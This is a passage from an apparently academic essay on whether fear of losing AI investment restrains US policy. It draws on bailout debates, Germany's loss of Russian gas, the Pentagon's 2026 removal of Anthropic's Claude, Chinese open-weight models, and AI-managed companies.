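AI also affects growth through share prices, because people spend more when gains on their shares make them feel richer. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* describes this effect as even more important than capital spending. Bivens, an economist there, uses the standard estimate that losing $1 of share wealth reduces consumption by about 2 cents. A fall of $10 trillion would then cut consumption by around $200 billion, or 0.65 per cent of GDP. In a House resolution, Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, values the ten or so largest AI-related firms at more than $27 trillion in total, so they would have to lose over a third of their value to produce a fall of that size.

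If capital spending also fell back to its 2025 level, as in the last row of the table, the combined loss would be about 1.1 per cent of GDP. Bivens puts the economy's sustainable growth rate at under 2 per cent and calls a one-point shock "halfway to recession". Unemployment would start to rise, which would worry any president, but the economy would not come close to halting. The calculation assumes that banks and other lenders survive the fall, and would greatly understate the loss if they did not.

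Officials may act on the gross figures anyway, and a frightening estimate can restrain them even if it is wrong.

### Growth as an argument against regulation

On 18 November 2025 Trump wrote on social media that AI investment was making the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world, but that "overregulation by the States is threatening to undermine this Growth Engine". According to Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025), House Republicans were then trying to put a ban on state AI laws into a defence bill. Trump clearly thought the growth argument would persuade people, but it may not have been his own reason for opposing state regulation, since the same post complained that some states wanted to make AI "woke".

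Six days later Sacks, who was still in office, came closer to Lindblom's argument. He cited a report that AI-related investment accounted for about half of economic growth and wrote that a reversal would risk a recession. "We can't afford to go backwards," he added, as Asianet Newsable reported. Sacks had influence over AI policy, and he was describing the danger Lindblom had in mind. But he already opposed most AI regulation, so the statement does not show that fear of a recession changed his position.

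In January 2026 Sacks gave a different reason for opposing state laws. If the states passed 1,200 of them, he told the software executive Marc Benioff, "I worry that we could lose the AI race", according to Fortune (2026). A December executive order had also justified limits on state regulation by the need for global dominance in AI. Neither argument depends on AI contributing to this year's growth.

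By May, Sacks was writing that stopping progress in AI "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He had left his post by then, so this is better evidence of an investor's view than of an official's. According to Casar's resolution, Sacks had interests in at least 449 companies with ties to AI while he was in the White House.

The order of events also suggests that growth was not the original motive. Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office, before AI investment had become a common explanation for American growth. The growth argument may have strengthened his position since then.

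### Nvidia in November 2026

Trump gave the most direct evidence of his motives in a dispute over one executive. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI developers use. *No AI company is too big to fail* (Schiff, 2026) puts AI companies' loss in value over the first six days at $500 billion.

Nvidia's board did not intend to bring Huang back, but Trump and other senior officials lobbied it over a weekend, and it reinstated him on 23 November. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang* that Trump said the falling share price had helped his case. Trump also said he had assured the board that his administration would not punish Nvidia for possible violations of export controls or securities laws if it rehired Huang. On 1 December he told reporters, "We stopped a market collapse with our actions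 on Nvidia."

Trump offered Nvidia leniency and then described the result as saving the market. Nobody has reported that Nvidia asked for leniency, which fits Lindblom's claim that officials look after business without being pressed. But Trump may have had other reasons. He regarded Huang as an ally, and his investment accounts had bought between $152,004 and $380,000 of Nvidia shares in September. It is also doubtful that he wanted a punishment in the first place, because The New York Times reported that officials had briefed him in 2025 on Huang's relationship with the suspected spy and that he had chosen not to act.

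### The argument over a federal rescue

The public argument over rescuing AI companies began a year earlier. On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said at a Wall Street Journal event that the company hoped for a federal "backstop" to help finance its data centres. A government guarantee would let OpenAI borrow more cheaply. Friar soon said she had chosen the wrong word and that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop.

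The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Sacks wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI, arguing that America had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Later that month Sacks warned of a recession. Some readers took this as support for a bailout, which he denied.

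Democrats also ruled out a rescue. "Should this bubble pop, we should not be entertaining a bailout," Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez told a House hearing (Johnson 2025). Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) made an electoral case against a bailout in *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*. They argued that the perception that Barack Obama had rescued bankers and abandoned ordinary people had damaged his presidency, and that Democrats should not repeat the mistake.

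On 29 October 2026 Casar and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, introduced their resolution with 11 colleagues (Congressional Progressive Caucus, *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout*, 2026). It opposes using emergency Federal Reserve loans, share purchases or debt guarantees to rescue insolvent AI companies or financial firms exposed to them. It calls for such companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy and for the government to help workers and pensioners instead. Democrats won the House a few days later, and Manríquez (2026), in *'Let Them Fail'*, expects Waters to chair the committee.

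Senator Adam Schiff of California made the same case in The Wall Street Journal on 19 November. He wrote that AI would attract nearly $1 trillion of investment in 2026, and that smaller companies were borrowing against chips, data centres and future rent. Banks, insurers and pension funds, he said, were lending to them through arrangements that hid who would bear the losses. He warned that investors might be counting on a rescue like the one in 2008, and said Congress should tell them in advance that none would come. Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) quotes a report that he would be the first senator to introduce a resolution against AI bailouts.

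It is hard to make lenders believe a promise not to rescue AI companies. Suppose the collapse of a group of these companies would cost the economy $500 billion and a rescue would cost $100 billion. Before a crisis, promising not to rescue them costs nothing and makes lenders more careful. Once the companies are failing, keeping the promise costs $400 billion more than breaking it. Both resolutions would express an opinion without taking away any agency's legal powers. Casar's resolution also leaves room for a rescue because it mostly concerns "insolvent" firms. In a panic, officials could call a company solvent but short of cash, and it would be hard to prove them wrong at the time.

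Sacks had a better reason to think that the government could refuse a rescue. When an AI company goes bankrupt, a competitor can buy its data centres and run them. The collapse of a large bank does much wider damage, so the case for rescuing AI companies would rest mainly on the risk to their lenders. Schiff thinks those lenders may be dangerously exposed, while Bivens doubts that AI companies' financing is as fragile as that of the housing boom. As with the banks, borrowing costs would be better evidence of what lenders expect than politicians' promises.

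### Government stakes in AI companies

While politicians argued about a rescue, the administration was considering buying shares in successful AI companies. Chen (2026), in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*, reported in June that it was discussing a stake in OpenAI but had not agreed final terms. Trump presented such stakes as a way for the American people to share in AI's success, according to Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*. The government already owned about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, and by December CBS News counted stakes in 41 companies, in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

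The US government could take a stake in Nvidia next. Trump told the New York Post on 24 November that he had thought about asking for one and that it was "probably not too late" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports*). White House officials said the idea deserved to be taken seriously, but nobody had made a proposal (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Trump Says He "Stopped A Market Collapse" By Stepping In*).

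A stake would give the public part of the profits, much as the warrants did in the American bank rescue. It would also give the government a new reason to avoid upsetting shareholders. Casar's resolution mentions an AI firm worth about 16 per cent of GDP, or roughly $5 trillion. A 10 per cent stake in such a company would be worth $500 billion, so a 5 per cent fall in its share price would cost the government $25 billion on paper. Nvidia's shares fell 5 per cent in the week before Tiarsmith's article.

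The government might keep taking stakes in companies under a different president. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives are considering how they could use these stakes for their own goals.

### Rules that passed anyway

Congress has twice refused to stop the states from regulating AI. In 2025 Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025) recounts that the Senate struck out the ban after the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support. The vote was 99 to 1. An attempt to put a ban into the defence bill later that year also failed, despite Trump's post supporting it.

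Several US states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

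These laws are weaker evidence against Lindblom than they look, because they cost the companies little. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, after the governor negotiated it down from $10 million. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter bill, which OpenAI said would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Fear of losing companies may have contributed to the veto, but its effect can't be separated from that of his other reasons, including his objection that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. He signed the present law a year later. American states before 1935 also preferred laws that cost employers little, but employers then could escape a state's law by moving, whereas a developer that leaves California still has to obey its AI law if it does business there.

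On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B, a news organisation.

Lindblom assumed that voters punish politicians who drive investment away, but here they voted to keep it out. This is easier for a town than for a country, because the town avoids the noise and higher bills, and national growth hardly changes if the company builds elsewhere. A nationwide ban would be a better test of Lindblom's assumption. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a temporary one (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Rep. Casar's office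 says he has also proposed taxing certain uses of AI. At least some politicians are willing to risk slowing the boom, although a proposal from a party without a majority carries little risk.

The federal government has also investigated AI companies. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios reported that Anthropic had warned the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change its models. An inquiry is not yet a penalty, but officials would probably not have started one if they were very afraid of disturbing AI investment.

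### AI companies that ask for limits

Some of the companies want more regulation. In September 2026, Schiff wrote that he was glad the biggest ones were "clamoring for regulation" (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November he proposed testing new models externally, giving the government power to block risky training, and waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

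A company that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others, so it can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still keep going at full speed until there is one. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were trying to write rules to protect themselves from competitors. Either way, the largest investors are unlikely to stop investing because of a limit they asked for.

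These requests help to separate the possible reasons for opposing AI rules, because each reason should lose its force under different conditions.

| Reason for opposing AI rules | What should weaken it |
|---|---|
| Fear of a slump | Other industries start to drive growth |
| Lobbying | The companies themselves ask for rules |
| Rivalry with China | China accepts the same limits |
| Belief in the technology | AI progress disappoints |

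Sacks's reaction suggests that the leading developers do not simply dictate policy, because if they did, Amodei's plan should have won officials over. But other parts of the industry lobby too, and they want different things. Nvidia, for example, sells fewer chips if its customers slow down. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a group of political committees that raised more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict AI rules.

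Rivalry with China cannot be the whole explanation either. In 2025 the administration let Nvidia sell some chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December it allowed sales of a more powerful chip for 25 per cent. A government that cared only about staying ahead of China would have been reluctant to agree, although officials argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

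Belief in the technology is the hardest motive to distinguish from fear of a slump, because someone who expects AI to transform the economy will also expect regulation to cost a great deal. The two differ in timing, since a slump would hurt within a year or so, while most of the gains from better AI would come later. Sacks's warning about a recession concerned the near future, while his remarks about the race mostly did not.

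Opponents of AI regulation often appeal to growth, and Trump connected his actions in the Nvidia case to the market. But there is no case yet of officials giving up a rule they wanted because they expected companies to invest less. The constraint is probably strongest for measures that would stop construction across the country, and those have not come close to passing. The new House majority may provide a better test from January 2027. If Democrats who now favour a tax on AI or a halt to data centres drop the idea after seeing a forecast of lower investment, researchers will have the kind of case needed to support Lindblom's argument.

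## Removing a supplier: Russian gas and AI models

Nobody knows how much American growth would suffer if AI companies cut their investment because of a new law. The German government had a similar worry in March 2022, when it refused to stop buying Russian gas because it expected an economic disaster. Russia had cut off the gas by September, so Germany soon found out how justified the worry was.

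Germany was trying to predict the replacement cost of Russian gas, meaning the money, time and lost output involved in doing without a supplier. Governments can estimate this cost in advance, but they seldom learn whether the estimate was right unless they lose the supplier.

### The German gas forecasts

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, about 55 per cent of Germany's gas came from Russia, and gas provided more than a quarter of the country's energy. Germany had no terminals for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which arrives by ship, so it could not easily buy from suppliers overseas.

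*What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) estimated that an immediate end to Russian energy imports would reduce German output by 1 to 3 per cent in the first year, compared with continuing the imports. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations estimated a loss of 6 to 12 per cent. The head of an industry-funded institute warned of up to 3 million more unemployed, and the head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germans wanted to knowingly destroy their entire economy. Chancellor Olaf Scholz sided with industry. *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) quotes him warning that "entire branches of industry would have to shut down" and calling the economists' calculations irresponsible.

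Germany kept importing Russian gas. In June Russia reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline, to 40 per cent and later to about 20 per cent. Russia stopped it completely on 31 August, and four weeks later underwater explosions destroyed the pipeline.

Researchers who study anticipated reactions rarely get a case like this, in which a head of government publicly explained why he rejected a policy and someone else then carried it out, which tested his forecast. It is still unclear whether Scholz would have wanted an embargo if he had believed the lower estimate.

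### Estimating the cost

A first estimate of the output a country loses is the input's share of output multiplied by the fraction of the input lost. If gas accounts for 2% of output and a country loses 30% of its gas, its output falls by 2% × 30% = 0.6%. The reasoning is that firms buy gas until the last unit is worth only what they pay for it, so the price shows what a small loss would cost.

This is too low for a large loss. Firms give up the least valuable uses of gas first, and each further cut hurts more. The price rises to reflect this, so economists can improve the estimate by averaging what the country spends on gas before and after:

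loss ≈ fraction lost × (share before + share after) / 2.

If spending on gas rises from 2 to 8 per cent of output, the average share is 5 per cent and the loss is 1.5 per cent instead of 0.6. In one calculation, Bachmann and colleagues assumed that a 30 per cent cut would raise gas from 1.2 to 4.8 per cent of national spending. The loss is then 0.9 per cent, or about 1 per cent in the more exact version, which uses logarithms.

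In March 2022 nobody knew what the share would be afterwards, so this was a guess. But the formula helps to check other people's forecasts. For the same cut to cost 12 per cent, spending on gas would have to rise to about two thirds of all national spending, which is hard to believe. The formula is rough for changes that large, and it leaves out the recession that can follow when worried consumers spend less, as did Bachmann and colleagues' model. The highest loss their model produced was 2.3 per cent, which they rounded up to 3 as a safety margin.

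How much the share rises depends on how easily firms and households can replace gas with something else, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.05, firms reduce their use of gas relative to other inputs by only about 0.5 per cent when its relative price rises by 10 per cent. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) shows how much even this small amount of substitution matters.

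| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if gas supply falls by 20% (gas is 1% of output) | The same, if gas is 2% of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 20% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

In the first row, every product needs a fixed amount of gas, so a fifth of the country's workers and machines are idle. The most pessimistic forecasters imagined something like this. They thought there would be no glass without gas, no medicine bottles without glass, and no medicine for hospitals without bottles.

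Moll and colleagues think industry leaders were right about individual factories but wrong about the economy. A chemical plant may be unable to make ammonia without gas, but its customers can import ammonia. Substitution also gets easier with time. A German manufacturer converted a glass furnace from gas to fuel oil, which can't be done overnight.

### How Germany managed without Russian gas

The German economy grew by almost 2 per cent in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter, and it hardly grew in the first nine months of 2023. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany used about 20 per cent less gas than in previous years, with industry using 26 per cent less and households 17 per cent less. Production in the most energy-intensive industries, such as chemicals and glass, fell by up to 20 per cent, but Moll and colleagues found that the rest of industry hardly suffered.

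These figures do not test the forecasts directly, because nobody can observe how the German economy would have done with Russian gas. But if the cut-off had reduced output by 12 per cent, the economy would otherwise have grown by about 12 per cent, which is absurd. The estimate of 1 to 3 per cent is much more plausible, although two of the three economists who judged it a success had helped produce it.

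Germany also bought more gas from other countries, including American LNG that came through Dutch terminals, and opened its first LNG terminal in December 2022. The mild winter helped too, but it cannot explain all of the saving, since another study that allowed for temperature found a larger reduction, of 23 per cent, in the second half of 2022.

The government also announced up to €200 billion in support. It limited the price of gas for households, but only for 80 per cent of their usual consumption, so a family that turned down the heating still saved the full market price of the gas it didn't use. Bachmann and colleagues had advised keeping gas expensive so that people would adjust quickly. Hassan (2023) argues in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* that good policy was key to the outcome, because the predictions assumed that prices would keep giving people a reason to save. If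 the government had simply made gas cheap, Germany might have run short.

The subsidies moved part of the cost from gas users to taxpayers. GDP is a poor measure of that cost, because a country that pays three times as much for imported gas is poorer even if its factories produce as much as before. Later official figures show that the German economy also shrank in 2023 and 2024, though weak exports and higher interest rates contributed. So the full cost was probably higher than the early growth figures suggested, but it was far lower than Scholz had feared.

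Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany could have got through the winter even if it had embargoed Russian gas in March. Its gas stores were about 65 per cent full at the end of the winter, and without the Russian gas it imported from April to August they would still have been about 25 per cent full. A colder winter would have reduced this margin. Moll and colleagues conclude that German leaders overestimated their dependence and were more cautious towards Russia than they needed to be. Hacker and Pierson warned that a government may give up a policy because of a bad forecast, and this is a clear example.

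Russia also suffered, because its state gas company, Gazprom, had no other pipelines that could carry the same gas to new customers. In 2023 Gazprom made its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

### The order to stop using Anthropic's models

In 2026 the US government chose to drop a major supplier, which Germany had refused to do. Its defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon had signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

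That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not address the mass surveillance AI makes possible. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon held that a supplier must not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of a critical capability.

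On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) reproduces the orders that followed.

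| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar users. Hegseth bans military contractors from all business with Anthropic. |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk. |
| Early March | The Pentagon's chief information officer allows 180 days for removal. |
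| 26 March | A federal judge in San Francisco suspends the orders. |
| 2 April | A second Pentagon memo restarts the 180 days, which now end on 29 September. |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a separate designation under another law. |
| 27 August | The San Francisco judge rules against the government. |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the separate designation by two votes to one. |

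The two courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, though she said the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked. In Washington, the majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

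The remaining ban is much narrower than the one Trump and Hegseth announced. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, and contractors cannot use it in their work for the Pentagon (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)). But contractors can use it for other customers, and other federal agencies can still work with Anthropic, as MeriTalk explained after the split rulings in the spring.

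### How long the removal took

Some agencies dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it the day Trump gave the order, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. The Pentagon found this harder. In mid-March its chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start replacing Claude in military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

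Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) explains that software companies often build on each other's products, so a user may not know that an application relies on it. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long.

By 10 September, the Pentagon had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers (Constantin 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). It was due to move the rest by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Google's Gemini was already on the Pentagon's main AI portal, and xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined it on 31 August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise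 genAI portal*). On 5 October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products (정 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

The removal therefore took a little over seven months instead of six. Circlo, a secondhand source, reports estimates of 12 to 18 months and opposition from IT staff and contractors who thought Claude was better than its competitors. As in Germany, some of the people who expected a difficult transition would have to make it themselves, so they were well placed to know the difficulties but also had a reason to stress them.

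Replacing a supplier can be disruptive even when the deadline is met. Parameter reports, also secondhand, that some staff went back to Excel for work Claude had done, and that the data company Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, a system for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. Nobody has published a figure for the lost time.

The first estimate from the gas debate would be of little use here. The agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.01 per cent of a defence budget of roughly $1 trillion, so the formula would put the cost of losing all of it at 0.01 per cent. That leaves out what contractors spent on Claude. More importantly, economists can judge how badly people need gas from how much its price rises in a shortage, but the price of Claude did not rise when the Pentagon stopped buying it.

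For an AI model, it is more useful to add up the lost work and the cost of switching. Suppose an agency spends $10 million a year on a model that supports work worth $1 billion. Without the model, it gets 10 per cent less done for three months, a loss of $25 million, and 2 per cent less for the rest of the year, a loss of $15 million. Rewriting and retesting its software costs another $15 million. The total replacement cost is $55 million, more than five times the annual bill.

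### Who depended on whom

The government evidently needed Claude for some purposes. It ordered an immediate stop to using Claude but gave the military six months, and Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying a product that he was also prepared to call a security risk. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to the company that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. News reports cited by Judge Lin said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it.

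But the Pentagon also had good alternatives to Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use its legal powers or do without the best models. The events of 2026 are therefore evidence of how hard it is to replace one AI supplier with another, but very little evidence of how hard it would be to give up AI. Germany's experience is more informative about giving up a resource, because the country used a fifth less gas as well as finding new suppliers.

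Anthropic told the court that the full ban could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That is at least twenty times the annual value of its Pentagon agreement, although a company seeking an injunction has reason to give a high figure. Most of the danger came from the ban on doing business with military contractors, not from losing the Pentagon as a customer. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the orders. The government's hold over the company came largely from its power to set rules for other firms, a kind of power Strange would have recognised. Anthropic still refused to give in, which shows that heavy dependence does not guarantee a company's compliance.

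The dispute was also about what an AI supplier can do to a customer who already has its model. The Pentagon warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not rebut this. Government lawyers later stressed a different danger, that the company might secretly alter a model before delivering it.

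Customers burn gas and need more every day, so Russia could harm Germany just by closing a valve. An installed AI model keeps working, so the supplier's main power is to withhold the next version. Losing access to new versions still matters when models improve every few months, but the customer has time to look for another supplier.

### Downloaded models that are hard to leave

A supplier has even less power to refuse if it has published its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers indefinitely. Many of the best models with published weights are Chinese, and nobody in China can take back a copy that an American company has downloaded.

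In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees nevertheless warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called the dependence a security risk and said removing the models later would take years.

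That may be too pessimistic, since the Pentagon removed Claude in about seven months. The chairs also had a reason to stress how hard a later removal would be, because they wanted Congress to act soon. But the Pentagon could give orders to its own staff and contractors, while a wider removal would involve thousands of independent companies. Many of them will have retrained a model on their own data and built products around it, and some may not know that a product they bought contains one. The American alternatives may also cost more.

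It therefore helps to separate a supplier's power to refuse from a user's cost of leaving.

| | The supplier can cut the user off | The supplier cannot cut the user off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving is cheap | A ministry subscribes to one of several similar chatbots. | A firm uses a downloaded model for a simple task that many models can do. |
| Leaving is costly | Germany buys gas from Russia through a pipeline. | A firm has built its main product around a downloaded Chinese model. |

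A supplier can demand concessions only if it can cut the user off and leaving would hurt the user. The developer of a downloaded model cannot cut off the copies already in use. But the harm from giving up the model can still limit what a government does. Suppose Congress considered banning Chinese models and then dropped the idea because a forecast showed that thousands of American companies would lose money. American companies would keep using the models, even though the Chinese developers had done nothing to prevent the ban and perhaps earned nothing from that use.

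The chairs proposed keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. The second measure would make it easier for everyone to stop using Chinese models, much as an LNG terminal gave Germany another source of gas. It would also make a later ban easier to pass.

### How delegation becomes harder to reverse

Germany found it easier to cope without Russian gas as time passed, because firms kept finding substitutes. But while a supplier is still available, replacing it often gets harder the longer a customer relies on it. An organisation that gives work to an AI system may gradually lose the people and equipment it would need to take the work back.

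*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself mean losing control permanently, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A government can keep the legal right to decide long after it has lost the option of replacing the system. For example, a minister may be legally entitled to switch off an AI benefits system but unable to do so in practice because nobody else can pay the benefits.

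Suppose a tax office hands the work of its 100 caseworkers to an AI system and moves them to other jobs. Each year, a tenth of those who remain leave and are not replaced. If the office later has to return to manual work, each experienced caseworker can train one newcomer a year, so the number of experienced caseworkers doubles each year.

| Years since the AI system took over | Caseworkers who know the job | Time needed to get back to 100 |
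|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | None |
| 5 | 59 | 9 months |
| 10 | 35 | 18 months |
| 20 | 12 | 3 years |

Each year of delegation adds nearly two months to the recovery, until the last caseworker leaves and nobody remains to train new ones. The example optimistically assumes that people remember a job they have not done for 20 years, and that 100 caseworkers would still be enough. If the AI system made it practical to check ten times as many tax returns, the office would need many more people to replace it or would have to check fewer returns.

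Skills may decline even among people who stay in the job. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot precancerous growths. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found growths fell from 28.4 per cent before the centres introduced it to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The patients in the two periods may have differed, so the study does not prove that AI caused the decline. But a drop of this size within months would be a serious problem for a hospital that suddenly lost the system.

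An organisation can limit the damage by paying for a fallback. The agency in the earlier example would lose $55 million if it lost its only model. Suppose it could keep a second model tested and ready for $5 million a year, and that this would reduce the loss to $15 million. The fallback would then save $40 million when needed, so it is worth buying if the chance of losing the first supplier is above 12.5 per cent a year. If staff forget how to do the work themselves and the loss without a fallback grows to $115 million, the saving rises to $100 million and the threshold falls to 5 per cent.

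The fallback has to be independent of whatever might stop the first model. A second model in the same data centre is no help if the data centre fails, and a second Chinese model is no help if Chinese models are banned. The fallback is also easy to cut from the budget, because after ten years without an interruption the agency will have spent $50 million on something it has never used.

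## AI-run production with no investing owner

Investors limit governments because they can decline to invest. This power is less visible than a supplier's power to withhold a product, which Gazprom could use by closing a valve or Anthropic by refusing to deliver its next model. If AI systems came to run most production, whether anyone could still decline to invest would depend on who owned the companies. The owners might be private shareholders, a foundation or the state, and some lawyers think a company could have no owners.

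### Private shareholders with AI managers

Since April 2026 an AI agent called Luna has managed Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco. It chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff, as Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. The shop is an experiment, and people still put up the money.

Proposals for larger companies keep investors too. Arbel (2026) describes an "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. Officials in Delaware, the legal home of more than two thirds of Fortune 500 companies, want to test an "artificial intelligence company". The draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would have an AI agent manage the company but require exactly one member, or owner, who must provide enough cash at the start. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) explain in *Delaware Secretary of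 State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* that the member must also keep the company adequately funded.

Lindblom's mechanism would work much as before in companies that AI manages for an investing owner, because the owner can put the money elsewhere. AI managers might speed it up. A human board may take months to reconsider a factory after a party proposes a new tax, but an AI manager could recalculate every planned investment the same day. If many companies used the same model, they might all cancel projects at once because of one mistaken forecast.

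### Foundations

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, with about 77 per cent of the votes and 28 per cent of the shares. Nobody owns the foundation, so no owner can collect its profits. OpenAI has had a similar arrangement since its reorganisation in October 2025, which left its foundation with about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint the board.

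Denmark still depends on Novo Nordisk even though a foundation owns part of the company. The foundation needs dividends to pay for research grants, and ordinary investors own the other shares. The company also still chooses where to build, and in 2024 it announced a $4.1 billion factory in North Carolina. Without the drug industry, the Danish economy would hardly have grown in 2023, so Danish ministers have as much reason to care about Novo Nordisk's plans as Irish ministers have to care about Eli Lilly's.

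In Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, a foundation's grants would count as profits that the owner withdraws. If the foundation expected a tax on withdrawals to start next year, it could pay out several years' grants now, leaving less to invest. This could cause the same slump as an owner withdrawing the money for personal spending.

### State ownership

A state that owns the producers does not have to persuade anyone to invest. State oil companies and the firms of the former socialist countries show which problems state ownership solves and which remain.

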